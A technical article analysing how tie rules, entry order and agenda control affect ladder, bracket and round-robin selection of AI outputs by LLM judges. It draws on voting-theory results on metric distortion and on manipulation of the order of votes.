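The coin-flip chances follow from the number of wins that each candidate needs.

Suppose that the first four outputs in the list come from model A and the last four from model B. A ladder always selects an output from A if the incumbent survives ties, and one from B if the challenger advances. If a coin flip decides ties, the ladder still favors B, selecting one of its outputs 15 times in 16. Only the bracket gives the models equal chances.

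Shuffling the candidates first gives each one a 1 in 8 chance under any of these rules.

A developer can also make the ladder fair without shuffling, by using a weighted coin. When the second candidate enters, it advances with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on up to 1/8. Candidate k must win its own flip and then survive all the later ones, so its chance of winning is

```
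1/k × k/(k + 1) × (k + 1)/(k + 2) × ... × 7/8 = 1/8
```

If some matches have clear winners, the program should count only the candidates tied for the lead and restart the count at one whenever a challenger wins outright. This gives the tied leaders an equal chance of being selected, as long as any two candidates that tie with a third also tie with each other.

### When only some candidates tie

Suppose three of the eight candidates are equally good, the other five are clearly worse, and the judge makes no mistakes. The three good candidates enter second, fifth and seventh. The second entrant wins the ladder if incumbents win ties, and the seventh wins if challengers do. If a coin flip decides each tie, the seventh wins half the time, and the second and fifth each win a quarter of the time.

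All three rules select an equally good answer, so, as with seeding, a quality test would not reveal that the training text had changed.

The choice also affects quality if the judge misses real differences. Landesberg gives an example with four answers whose true values are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same mark, choosing at random yields 0.74 on average, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

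A judge can also declare a tie when one candidate is better. Suppose that one of eight candidates is the best, and that the judge prefers it to any rival 65% of the time, declares a tie 30% of the time and prefers the rival 5% of the time. If a coin flip settles each tie, the best candidate wins 80% of its matches, as in the earlier calculations. Other tie rules considerably change its chance of winning the ladder.

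| Tie rule | Best candidate enters first | Best candidate enters last | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent survives | 70% | 65% | 58% |
| Coin flip | 21% | 80% | 42% |
| Challenger advances | 5% | 95% | 33% |

Letting the incumbent survive ties works best on average because a candidate challenges at most once but may have to defend its lead many times. Once the best candidate is in the lead, only an outright loss can remove it. However, it may never take the lead, because a tie eliminates a challenger. If it enters second, it must win its first match outright and then avoid losing any of the next six, which happens 48% of the time.

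After shuffling, this ladder picks the best candidate more often than a bracket that breaks ties by coin flip, which picks it 51% of the time. These figures assume that each verdict is independent of the others. They also count only how often the best candidate wins, and losing it matters little if the winner is nearly as good.

### A chain of small losses

Letting the challenger advance can do more damage than any single tie suggests. Suppose each candidate has a quality score and the judge notices only differences of at least five points. Eight candidates enter a ladder in this order:

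```
80   76   72   68   64   60   56   52
```

The judge can't tell an output that scores 80 from a challenger that scores 76, so the challenger advances. The same thing happens when the 76 faces a 72, and in every later match. The final winner scores 52, although the judge would easily have preferred the 80 if it had compared the two.

The next table shows the results for this order and for its reverse.

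| Tie rule | Winner when the best enters first | Winner when the best enters last |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent survives | 80 | 76 |
| Coin flip | 80 half the time, 76 a quarter of the time, and so on down to 52 one time in 128 | 80 about two-thirds of the time, otherwise 76 |
| Challenger advances | 52 | 80 |

When coin flips decide ties, the chain usually stops early, so the average loss is about four points. If the 80-point candidate beats the 76-point one, it also wins every later match, because the remaining candidates are at least eight points worse and the judge can detect that gap.

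If incumbents survive ties, the winner is always less than five points worse than the best candidate. Under this rule, the incumbent's quality never falls, because only a noticeably better challenger can replace it. When the best candidate enters, it either takes the lead or ties with an incumbent less than five points below it. (Some voting bodies protect the incumbent further by requiring more than a bare majority to replace it.)

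If challengers advance on ties, the possible loss grows with the length of the ladder. Each match can add almost five points to the loss, so it can reach almost 35 points after seven matches and almost 315 after the 63 matches of a 64-candidate ladder, if the scale goes that far. In a bracket of eight, ties can cause at most three such drops, because there are three rounds and the decline continues only if the candidate that advances from a tie loses in a later round.

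Shuffling makes long chains unlikely. In this example, the winner is at least one step below the best only if 80 enters before 76, which has a 1 in 2 chance. It is at least two steps below only if 80, 76 and 72 enter in that order, which has a 1 in 6 chance. The chance is 1 in 24 for at least three steps and 1 in 40,320 for all seven. The average loss is 2.9 points if challengers advance and 1.5 if incumbents survive.

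Real judges don't have such a sharp threshold. Landesberg found that when GPT-5's separate marks tied, direct comparison was right 66.3% of the time for small true gaps and 94.1% for large ones. A judge that sometimes detects small losses will break many chains before they get long. A developer can check for a chain by comparing the final winner with the earlier incumbents, since a large total decline should be easy to see even if no single step was.

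### Rules that developers use

**Coin flips.** As noted earlier, Guan and Du choose at random when a judge contradicts itself, and again if the panel's votes are level.

Random votes can outweigh a real preference. Suppose one judge consistently prefers solution A, two contradict themselves and two abstain. If both random votes go to B, which happens a quarter of the time, B wins by two votes to one. If contradictions counted as abstentions, A would always win. Guan and Du describe discarding order-dependent verdicts in their appendix, which would have this effect, but in their description of the method they assign those verdicts at random.

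Breaking ties with a coin flip favours neither candidate within a match, but in a ladder it favours candidates that enter late. Also, unless the program records the votes, a candidate that advanced on three coin flips looks the same as one that won three unanimous decisions.

Zhou and colleagues used a round-robin to test judges on ten responses to each prompt. Each judge compared every pair twice, once in each display order. A response that won both times earned one point, and if the verdict reversed, each response earned half a point. The response with the most points won, and ties for the top score were broken at random.

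Scoring a tie as half a point for each response doesn't work in a knockout, where one response must leave after each match. In a round-robin, it is clearly better than flipping a coin, because it gives each response the average result of a flip without the luck. Suppose one response wins five matches and ties four, while another wins six and loses three. With half points, the first leads by seven points to six. With coin flips, the first could score anywhere from five to nine, and would fail to finish ahead 5 times in 16.

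The rule treats every reversal as evidence that the two responses are equally good, even when slot bias caused it. A judge that always picked the first slot would give every response 4.5 points, and the winner would be random.

Cai and colleagues point out that averaging the two display orders can also distort the size of differences between candidates. Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge picks the first slot 88% of the time when candidates are equal. Without slot bias, the log-odds of preferring the better candidate would be 1 for each neighbouring pair and 2 for the top and bottom candidates. After averaging over both orders, they are about 0.45 and 1.05. The ranking is still right, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits these numbers exactly, because the two neighbouring gaps add up to 0.90, not 1.05. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the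 slot bias separately.

**Ties as training data.** De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma-4 model to write moral arguments, using the model itself as the judge. For each prompt it wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 pairs in both display orders. Reversed verdicts counted as ties, and the results became scores through the Rao–Kupper model, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties:

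```
P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + ν × exp(s(B))]
P(tie)       = 1 − P(A beats B) − P(B beats A)
```

The constant ν is greater than 1, and a larger value makes ties more likely. If ν is 2, two equally good candidates each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. A tie counts as evidence that two scores are close, whereas a coin flip discards that information. The method still ignores which slot the judge favoured, and it draws scores together even when slot bias caused the reversal and the arguments were unequal.

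Ties became more common during this training because the judge changed along with the model. On the 15,000 test pairs, the share the judge left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people about equally often (82.4% before and 82.2% after). If ties also became more common on the model's own arguments, the tie rule shaped more of the reward as training went on.

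*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes building preference pairs for a family of Japanese language models by scoring responses separately rather than comparing them in matches. A judge scored four responses to each prompt, from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or from 1 to 5 for safety. The highest-scoring response became the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output. If several responses tied for the highest or lowest score, the program picked among them at random, using a fixed seed, to get one chosen response and up to two rejected ones.

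A fixed seed lets anyone with the same scores and code rebuild the dataset, but it doesn't by itself make the selection fair. If a program restarts its random number generator from the same seed for every prompt, the same position in the list may win every tie of a given size.

The Japanese team also required the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by at least two points for helpfulness and one for safety, so prompts on which all four responses tied produced no training pairs. The random choice among tied responses affected only which top or bottom response the model learned from, but it left the other top responses out of the data. Some other developers also drop pairs with inconsistent verdicts.

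**Length or another feature.** A program could break ties by picking the longer or shorter answer. Landesberg tested something similar by using length to adjust the marks of five judges. On average, this raised recovery by 2.6 percentage points. But it lowered pairwise agreement with the reference labels by 3.7 points, because length broke ties in ways that didn't match quality. A rule like this also settles every tie in the same direction, which biases the training data towards long or short answers whatever the judge prefers.

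Landesberg also had the judge mark each answer five times and averaged the marks. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties seem to have been between answers that the judge couldn't rank reliably. Re-marking only the top two answers when they were close reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

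## How much worse than the best the final winner can be

When challengers win ties, a ladder can start with an output that scores 80 and finish with one that scores 52. A similar decline can happen without any ties when a panel decides by majority, because a different majority may prefer each new winner. Voting theorists have worked out how large such a decline can be.

### Metric distortion

As in McKelvey's theorem, voters and candidates are points in a space, and each voter prefers closer candidates. A candidate's cost is the sum of its distances from all the voters, and the best candidate is the one with the lowest cost. The votes show who prefers whom but not by how much, so a voting rule may pick a worse one. Its metric distortion is the largest value that this ratio can take over all the positions that fit the votes:

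```
cost of the winner / cost of the best candidate
```

A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks the best candidate. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) show in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* that it can be 3 with two candidates and an evenly split vote. Suppose a and b are two units apart and the rule picks a. The voters who prefer b may be at b, while those who prefer a are halfway between the two and hardly care which wins. The average distance is then 1.5 to a and 0.5 to b, a ratio of 3.

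In a majority vote between two candidates, the winner's average distance from the voters is never more than three times the loser's. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gives a short proof. Let D be the distance between the winner and the loser. At least half the voters prefer the winner, and each of them is at least D/2 from the loser, so the loser's average distance is at least D/4. At most half the voters are closer to the loser, each by at most D, so the winner's average distance exceeds the loser's by at most D/2. That is at most twice the loser's average distance, which gives the factor of three.

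The same limit applies to a Condorcet winner, which beats every rival by a majority. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) give its distortion as 3 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. So even when entry order can't change the winner, the winner's total distance from the voters may be up to three times that of the best candidate.

If the winner hasn't beaten the best candidate directly, a chain of wins still limits the damage. Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, proves a bound for chains of any length. For a chain of k majority wins, the first candidate costs at most 2k + 1 times as much as the last. Applied to the three formats, this gives:

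| Format | Longest chain needed | Limit for 8 candidates | Limit for 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | n − 1 wins | 15 | 127 |
| Bracket | log₂ n wins | 7 | 13 |
| Round-robin | 2 wins | 5 | 5 |

The round-robin needs only two wins because its leader beats every rival or beats someone who does.

### The worst ladder

In *Stay or Switch?*, Fujii and colleagues study an election that works exactly like a ladder. The voting rule receives only the votes from the matches that take place. If the majority decides each match, the distortion after T candidates is 2T − 1.

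An example shows that this limit is tight. On a line, M voters are at 0 and M are at 1, and candidates enter at 0, 2, −2, 4 and −4, in that order. One more voter is off the line, at distance T from every voter and candidate on it. A voter equally far from two candidates prefers the later one.

| Candidate | Position | Distance from voters at 0 | Distance from voters at 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
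| 1st | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3rd | −2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4th | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5th | −4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The voters at 1 are equally far from the first two candidates, so they choose the second. The distant voter also chooses the second, which wins by one vote. The voters at 0 are equally far from the second and third candidates, so they and the distant voter choose the third. Every challenger wins this way, and each win adds 2 to the sum.

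The distant voter breaks an otherwise even split but also adds T to every candidate's cost. With 1,000 voters at each point, the fifth candidate's cost is 9,005 and the first's is 1,005, a ratio of 8.96. The ratio approaches 9 as the number of voters grows. With two voters at each point, the ratio is 23/7, or about 3.3.

The example doesn't depend on ties. If each new candidate were slightly closer to the voters who are meant to choose it, they would prefer it, and the final cost would hardly change.

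The result depends on the entry order. If the voters keep the same preferences and the candidates enter in reverse, the best one wins. All five candidates are in the top cycle, but over the 120 possible orders the best wins 32 times, the second-best 48, the third 30, the fourth 8 and the worst 2. With many voters, a ladder with a shuffled entry order therefore has an average ratio of 3.3 instead of 9.

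### Making the incumbent harder to replace

A rule that favours the incumbent can slow this growth. Under the rule from Fujii and colleagues, the challenger replaces the incumbent only if the share of voters who prefer the incumbent is at most α, where α is no higher than one quarter.

Suppose α is 1/16 and eight challengers in a row replace the incumbent. At most 1/16 of the voters objected to each change, so at most half objected to at least one. At least half therefore prefer the latest incumbent to the original one, and the eight changes together do no more damage than a single majority win.

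However, the rule can reject a much better challenger. The incumbent stays if slightly more than 1/16 of the voters prefer it. Those voters may be halfway between the two candidates while everyone else is at the challenger's position. The incumbent's total distance from the voters is then almost 31 times the challenger's.

With a constant threshold, the distortion after T candidates is at most

```
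2/α + 8(T − 1)α + 1
```

The first term covers rejected challengers, and the second covers accumulated changes. A developer usually knows T in advance, so with at least five candidates they can minimise the total by setting α to 1/(2√(T − 1)), which makes the limit 1 + 8√(T − 1).

| Candidates | Votes a challenger needs | Limit with this threshold | Limit with simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81% | 22 | 15 |
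| 17 | 87.5% | 33 | 33 |
| 64 | 94% | 64 | 127 |
| 256 | 97% | 129 | 511 |

For a ladder of eight candidates, the threshold has a worse guarantee than simple majority. Its true worst case may be lower than the proven limit, but the proof gives no reason to use it with so few candidates. If the number of candidates isn't known in advance, a threshold that falls as 1/(4√t) keeps the distortion after t candidates to at most 12√t − 3.

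Under any deterministic rule, the distortion grows at least in proportion to √T. To prove this, Fujii and colleagues take k voters and k(k − 1) + 1 candidates. In each match, one voter prefers the incumbent and the other k − 1 prefer the challenger. The voters take turns being the one who prefers the incumbent.

- **If the rule always accepts the challenger,** it overrules each voter k − 1 times. Each time, the new winner may be two units farther from that voter and no closer to anyone else. Every voter's distance can then grow from 1 to 2k − 1.
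- **If the rule ever keeps an incumbent,** the k − 1 voters who wanted the challenger may be exactly at its position, with the remaining voter halfway between the two. The incumbent then costs 2k − 1 times as much.

The votes look the same in both cases, so they don't show which mistake to avoid. Three voters and seven candidates are enough to force a distortion of 5, and eight voters and 57 candidates are enough to force 15. Allowing the rule to bring back earlier losers doesn't help, because the comparisons that would show which one to bring back are still missing.

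### One voter for the whole ladder

Randomisation can keep the distortion constant. In persistent randomised dictatorship, the organiser picks one voter at random before the first match, and that voter decides every match. Since voters have consistent rankings, the final winner is that voter's favourite candidate.

The guarantee depends on what the "adversary", an imagined opponent who arranges the worst case, can observe. An oblivious adversary doesn't see who wins each match, so its choice of candidates can't depend on the random draw. With n voters, the expected distortion is then at most 3 − 2/n. An adaptive adversary sees each winner before choosing the next candidate, so it can work out which voter is in charge and then introduce a candidate that everyone else loves and that voter narrowly rejects. Even so, the distortion stays below 5. Fujii and colleagues prove that no randomised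 rule that uses only the ladder's comparisons can guarantee a constant below 3 against an oblivious adversary or below 5 against an adaptive one.

Drawing a new voter for each match removes this protection. Suppose four voters are at 0 and one is at 1. The first candidate is at 0 and the next seven are at 2, and the voter at 1 breaks ties in favour of the later candidates. If this voter decides even one match, the first candidate is eliminated. Over seven matches this happens 79% of the time, for an expected distortion of 7.3. If one randomly drawn voter decides every match, it happens 20% of the time and the expected distortion is 2.6.

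A labelling service that sends each match to whichever person is free resembles the riskier version, while giving each prompt's whole ladder to a single randomly chosen person resembles the safer version. The oblivious case applies if the developer generates all the candidates before the ladder starts. A system that writes new candidates in response to the current winner is closer to the adaptive case.

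### When voters rank everyone

The growth with √T comes more from missing comparisons than from permanent elimination. In another version, voters rank all the candidates that have arrived, but the rule must still choose between the incumbent and the challenger. A deterministic rule can then keep the distortion at or below 2 + √5, or about 4.24, however many candidates there are.

The rule keeps the incumbent as long as it passes a test against every other candidate. The incumbent passes against candidate B if at least 38.2% of voters prefer it to B, or if at least 38.2% prefer it to some third candidate C that at least 61.8% prefer to B. If the incumbent fails against a newcomer, the newcomer always passes and replaces it.

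Ghasemi and colleagues found the same guarantee independently. They proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee less than √13, or about 3.61, and that this is the best possible guarantee for three candidates. Fujii and colleagues proved that 2 + √5 is the best possible constant that holds for any number of candidates. The table compares the best guarantees in each setting.

| Comparisons available | Possible choices | Deterministic rule | Random rule, oblivious | Random rule, adaptive |
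|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder matches only | Incumbent or challenger | Grows with √T | 3 | 5 |
| Ladder matches only | Any candidate so far | Grows with √T | 3 | 5 |
| Full rankings | Incumbent or challenger | 4.24 | 3 | Between 3 and 4.24 |
| Full rankings | Any candidate so far | 3 | 2.11 to 2.12 | 2.11 to 2.12 |

The upper figure of 2.12 comes from Cai, Frank and colleagues, whose rule draws the winner from a single carefully chosen lottery.

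Ghasemi and colleagues also show how to run some lotteries one candidate at a time. The lottery must be "regular", meaning that adding a candidate never raises an existing candidate's chance of winning. If the incumbent's chance falls from 1/4 to 1/5 when a fifth candidate arrives, the rule keeps the incumbent with probability 4/5 and otherwise switches to the new candidate. The weighted coin that gives tied candidates equal chances in a ladder is a special case.

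### From elections to AI outputs

Both papers concern elections, and neither tests language models. Fujii and colleagues use the Roman Republic and the United States Congress as examples, and Ghasemi and colleagues describe a committee hiring one person from a series of applicants. The voters in both papers have fixed rankings and make no errors, so the bounds don't cover slot bias or verdicts that change when the judge repeats a comparison.

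A single judge with a fixed ranking is the only voter, so it picks its favourite in every entry order. The distortion by its own standards is therefore 1, though those standards may not match what users want. Large distortion requires voters who disagree, such as a panel of people or several judges that each assess a different aspect. If a panel of five never ties or abstains, each winner gets at least three votes, which lowers Kempe's bound for a ladder of eight from 15 to 12.3.

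The distance model may not suit judges that assess different aspects of an output. It implies that if two judges both rate one output highly, and one of them also rates a second highly, the other can't rate the second very low. But a judge of brevity and a judge of accuracy may both rate a short, correct answer highly, then give opposite ratings to a short, wrong one.

Ghasemi and colleagues also study voters without this restriction, where each voter divides one unit of value among the candidates. The possible loss is then much larger. With four voters and eight candidates, the best guarantee for a deterministic rule lies between 18.7 and 22.7, even with full rankings.

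Where the distance model does apply, samples from one AI model may be too similar for the winner to be much worse than the best candidate. If the best candidate is at an average distance r from the voters and every other candidate is within distance D of it, the winner's average distance from the voters is at most 1 + D/r times the best candidate's. If D is a tenth of r, the winner's average distance is at most 10% greater than the best candidate's, whatever the entry order.

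The ratio can also be large when the winner is only slightly worse than the best output. If the best output is almost perfect, with an average cost of 0.01, a winner with an average cost of 0.15 has 15 times the cost but may still be very good.

Worst cases also assume the least favourable arrangement of candidates. Anshelevich and colleagues report that when two candidates are drawn at random from the voters themselves, majority voting has a distortion between 1.5 and 2 instead of 3. AI outputs aren't drawn from their judges, so these figures don't apply directly. Ghasemi and colleagues leave to future work the case where candidates arrive in random order, as they would in a shuffled ladder.

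Voter errors can reverse the ranking of the rules. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) models voters who misorder candidates by chance, more often when the candidates are at similar distances. In one version, when one candidate is twice as far away as another, a voter prefers the farther one a fifth of the time. With many voters, choosing the candidate that wins the most majority contests has a distortion of at most 2. Letting one random voter choose has a distortion of at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 with m candidates, which is about 5 for 64 candidates. Without errors, the distortion is at most 5 for the first rule and 3 for the second. Persistent randomised dictatorship may therefore be a poor choice when individual judges are unreliable.

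Random errors can also reveal how strong a preference is, if the judge repeats each comparison often enough. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study voters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and measure distortion as lost value instead of added distance. If all the comparisons come from one set of scores, repeating each pair many times recovers those scores and the distortion falls to 1. A ladder that judges each pair at most once doesn't provide this information.

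Gölz and colleagues find that some loss is unavoidable when users have different scores and each makes only one comparison. If a typical user prefers a perfect output to a worthless one 99.3% of the time, every training method falls short of the best possible result by a factor of at least 2.5 for some population. They also find that standard training with a reward model can do far worse. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the loss from standard training is moderate unless the outputs in the comparison data differ greatly from those the model produced before training.

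## Random, habitual and deliberate orders

A ladder produces its worst results only when candidates enter in an unfavorable order. That order may come from a random shuffle, a habit such as the way a program sorts its files, or someone who wants a particular candidate to win. The source of the order matters for training because a model learns from thousands of selected outputs, and errors in different directions partly cancel.

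### When noise becomes bias

If all the candidates are independent samples from one model and the developer shuffles them before each ladder, the last place still has an advantage, but no kind of output is more likely to get it. Long outputs, for example, enter late on some prompts and early on others. Individual winners are still partly arbitrary, which wastes some of the judge's work, but the order doesn't bias training toward any kind of output.

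Order causes bias when a candidate's position is correlated with one of its properties. Suppose a developer collects four outputs per prompt from each of two equally good models, A and B, and the program always lists A's outputs first. The judge has no slot bias and makes independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair.

| How often the judge prefers the better output | Share of ladder winners from B |
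|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 50% | 94% |

With the 80% judge, B supplies about 82% of the winners however many prompts the developer adds. If the developer shuffled the outputs, B's share over 10,000 prompts would nearly always fall between 49% and 51%. A balanced bracket would give each model half the winners even without shuffling.

The same thing happens when a single output always has the same place. With the 80% judge and eight candidates that are equally good on average, a candidate that always enters last wins 38% of ladders, and one that always enters first wins 3%. Each would win 12.5% if the order were shuffled. A pipeline that adds the latest revision to the end of the list therefore teaches the model to write like the revisions, whether or not revising improved anything. If a pipeline puts the greedy output first (the one made by always picking the likeliest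 next word), it teaches the model to avoid that output.

Some habitual orders are easy to miss. Short outputs usually finish generating first, so if candidates enter the ladder as they finish, long ones get the best places. A program may also shuffle once and reuse that order for every prompt, so the same model or sampling setting always enters last.

Even a fresh shuffle for each prompt doesn't give every kind of output an equal chance if the judge's verdicts form cycles. Suppose a, b, c and d from the earlier voting example were four styles of answer, and the head-to-head results from that example held on every prompt. Shuffled ladders would pick style a 42% of the time and style d 8%, while shuffled brackets would pick a 67% of the time and never pick c or d. Shuffling removes the influence of the original order but doesn't show which format's result is right.

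### Setting the order on purpose

Parliaments rarely vote on proposals in random order. According to Bredereck and colleagues, the order may depend on the speaker, the government, when members submitted their proposals, or a convention such as taking the most extreme option first. Anyone who can influence the order may be able to influence the result.

Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, came to the subject through their flying club, which was going to choose its aircraft fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded from their research that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision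 through the agenda alone, but they didn't yet know how wide that range was or exactly which principles explained the influence.

An organiser who knows every vote can find an order that makes a chosen candidate win, if one exists. For n voters and m candidates, Bredereck and colleagues' method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to nm² + m³, which is trivial for eight candidates. If the organiser knows only parts of the voters' rankings, deciding whether a candidate could win becomes NP-complete, but it stays manageable when there are few candidates.

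In the real rankings described earlier, an organiser could seldom have made a losing option win a ladder by choosing the order. The successive procedure was easier to control. Under it, an average of 15.7% of the losing options could each have won with a suitable order in elections with up to four options, and 8.1% in larger ones.

Bredereck and colleagues also calculated how many cooperating voters someone would have to add to change a ladder's winner. The number averaged about 22% of the existing electorate in elections with up to eight options, and about 39% in those with more. In a parliament, 22% is a lot of people, but on a panel of five judges it is only one or two. Choosing who sits on a small panel may therefore be an easier way to control the result than choosing the order.

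### A chair who doesn't know the votes

The organiser may not need to know the votes. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) studies a committee that must rank all the candidates, not just pick one. The chair chooses which pair the committee votes on next, but has no vote and does not know how the committee will vote. The winner of each vote ranks above the loser. If x ranks above y and y ranks above z, then x also ranks above z without a vote.

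Curello and Sinander call a strategy regret-free if the chair could never have done clearly better, even with perfect knowledge of the votes. More exactly, no other choice of pairs would have produced a different ranking that agreed with the chair wherever the actual one did. They prove that a standard sorting method, insertion sort, has this property. The chair runs it as follows:

1. Put the two candidates you like least to a vote.
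2. Take the next candidate from the bottom of your own ranking and compare it with the highest-ranked candidate so far.
3. If it loses, compare it with the next one down, and so on until it wins or reaches the bottom.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until you have placed your favourite.

Three candidates are enough to show why this works. Suppose the chair prefers x to y and y to z, so the chair first offers y against z. If y wins, the chair should offer x against y, because a win for x also places x above z, even if the committee would have preferred z. Offering x against z would miss that opportunity. If z wins, the chair should offer x against z. Offering x against y would risk a loss that also places x below z, even if x could have beaten z. Curello and Sinander prove that the regret-free strategies are exactly those that avoid both errors.

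The four-candidate example shows how much the chair can gain. Suppose she prefers d, then c, a and b. She calls three votes in order: a beats b, c beats a, and d beats c. The committee has now adopted her full ranking. It never voted on the other three pairs, and would have rejected her preference on each, including b against d, where every voter prefers b.

Those three votes are also a ladder with entry order b, a, c, d. Curello and Sinander prove that, in general, the chair gets the same ranking as insertion sort by running a ladder from her least to her most favoured candidate, removing the winner, and running it again on the rest. A developer may use this kind of order by accident. A pipeline that sorts outputs from lowest to highest on an earlier score, or from oldest to newest revision, uses the order a chair would choose if she wanted the highest-scoring or newest output to win.

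The committee can also be one person with inconsistent preferences, advised by someone who decides what to ask, as in Curello and Sinander's example of Henry VIII and Cardinal Wolsey. Their results therefore cover a single AI judge whose verdicts form cycles, as long as the judge gives the same verdict whenever it compares the same pair. If the verdicts contain no cycles, every strategy produces the judge's ranking, so the chair has no influence.

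### Voters who look ahead

So far, voters have chosen the candidate they prefer in each match. Voters who know the order can instead consider how each choice affects the final result. When everyone votes sincerely in the ladder b, a, c, d, candidate c beats a and then loses to d. The third voter, who ranks the candidates c, a, b, d, can foresee this and does better to vote for a against c, because a will beat d in the final match. The first voter also supports a, so a wins the ladder.

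Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, builds on a simple way to find the winner when everyone reasons like this. It works backwards through the entry order:

```
list ← the last candidate to enter
for each earlier candidate, from the second-last back to the first:
    if it beats every candidate on the list, add it to the list
the candidate added most recently is the winner
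```

For the order b, a, c, d, the list starts with d. Candidate c loses to d and stays off the list. Candidate a beats d and joins it. Candidate b beats d but loses to a, so a wins. The next table gives the results for all 24 orders.

| Voters | a wins | b wins | c wins | d wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Looking ahead | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Looking ahead keeps these voters from choosing d, which they all rank below b. It also reverses the advantage of entering late. The last entrant won 18 of the 24 sincere ladders but wins none of these, because some candidate that beats it always joins the list. In general, when voters look ahead, the last entrant can win only if it is a Condorcet winner, and the same is true of the first candidate when they don't. Miller, Grofman and Feld describe the two kinds of voting as mirror images, one based on memory and the other on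 foresight.

The candidates that can win in some order when voters look ahead form the Banks set. A candidate belongs to it if it beats every other member of some group that contains no cycles, and no outside candidate beats the whole group. In the example, c beats a, and neither b nor d beats both of them, so c is in the set. Candidate d beats only c, and b beats both c and d, so d isn't in the set. Every member of the Banks set is a king (it beats each rival or beats someone who beats that rival), but some kings aren't in the set. Banks proves that without a Condorcet winner the set has at least three members, so order still matters. Finding one member is easy, but *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) reports that testing a particular candidate is NP-complete, and proves that computing the whole set is hard even with five voters.

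A chair can regain the lost power by choosing each challenger after seeing the latest result. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example in which the chair prefers w, then x, y and z, and the voters have these rankings:

```
Voter 1:  z  w  x  y
Voter 2:  x  y  z  w
Voter 3:  y  z  w  x
```

The status quo is z. If the voters are sincere, the chair proposes y, x and w in turn, each proposal passes, and w wins although all three voters prefer z. If the voters look ahead and the order is fixed, the best she can get is x. But if she can choose each of three proposals as she goes, w wins even if the voters look ahead. They accept y because they expect accepting it to lead to w and rejecting it to lead to x, and a majority prefers w to x. Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the chair always gets her favourite if and only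 if, for every other option, there is another that both she and a majority prefer to it. A program that picks or writes each new challenger in response to the current winner has the same flexibility, which an ordinary ladder lacks because its list is fixed in advance.

Other fixed agendas can also help the chair. Ordeshook and Schwartz, in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, point out that the theory of look-ahead voting mostly assumes the ladder format, while many real agendas, notably in the US Congress, have other shapes. Allowing these shapes increases the agenda's influence, even when voters look ahead.

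Most AI judges can't look ahead because each call shows them only two outputs, with no information about which candidates remain, how the rest of the panel will vote or what happens to the winner. Looking ahead also requires a goal for the final result. People who read all eight outputs before voting on them in a known order can do it more easily, as can an AI agent that runs a whole ladder in one session with instructions to get a certain kind of output chosen.

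Voters who could look ahead and vote strategically may not do so. Bredereck and colleagues quote a study that found strategic voting in Congress, but also cite research on Norway's parliament in which it very rarely succeeded. Curello and Sinander conclude that non-strategic voting appears to be the norm in Congress. They also show that when a committee votes on a complete ranking, no other way of voting ever gives a voter a clearly better ranking than sincere voting, and every other way sometimes gives a clearly worse one.

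*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether language models vote strategically, but reports no model results. The test gives a model a preference ranking, the voting rule and everyone else's ballots, then compares its vote with every ballot it could have cast. The planned study would run 600 elections and compare instructions to vote sincerely with instructions to vote strategically. None of its five voting rules is a ladder, so the results wouldn't directly show whether a model plans several matches ahead.

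### Copies and decoys

An organiser can also change the winner by changing which options are included. *Propose or Vote* (2025) notes that the result of successive pairwise votes depends heavily on which options are put to a vote and in what order.

An added candidate can act as a decoy, changing the winner without winning itself. In the running example, if only b, a and d enter, in that order, a beats both of the others. If the organiser adds c just before d, c beats a and then loses to d, so d wins. c works as a decoy only in that position, because it has no effect if it enters before a and wins the ladder if it enters after d.

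Yang (2025) explains in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* that adding candidates never helps the first candidate in a ladder, because it must beat every other candidate to win. For a candidate in any other position, a computer can quickly determine whether adding a limited number of candidates would make it win.

Adding a candidate that loses to everyone never changes the winner of a ladder, but it can change the winner of a bracket by changing who meets whom. Suppose a program pairs neighbours in the list a, c, b, d. Then c beats a, b beats d, and b beats c in the final. If e, which loses to everyone, is added to the front of the list, the first-round matches become e against a and c against b, with a bye for d. Now a beats e in the first round, b in the next round and d in the final.

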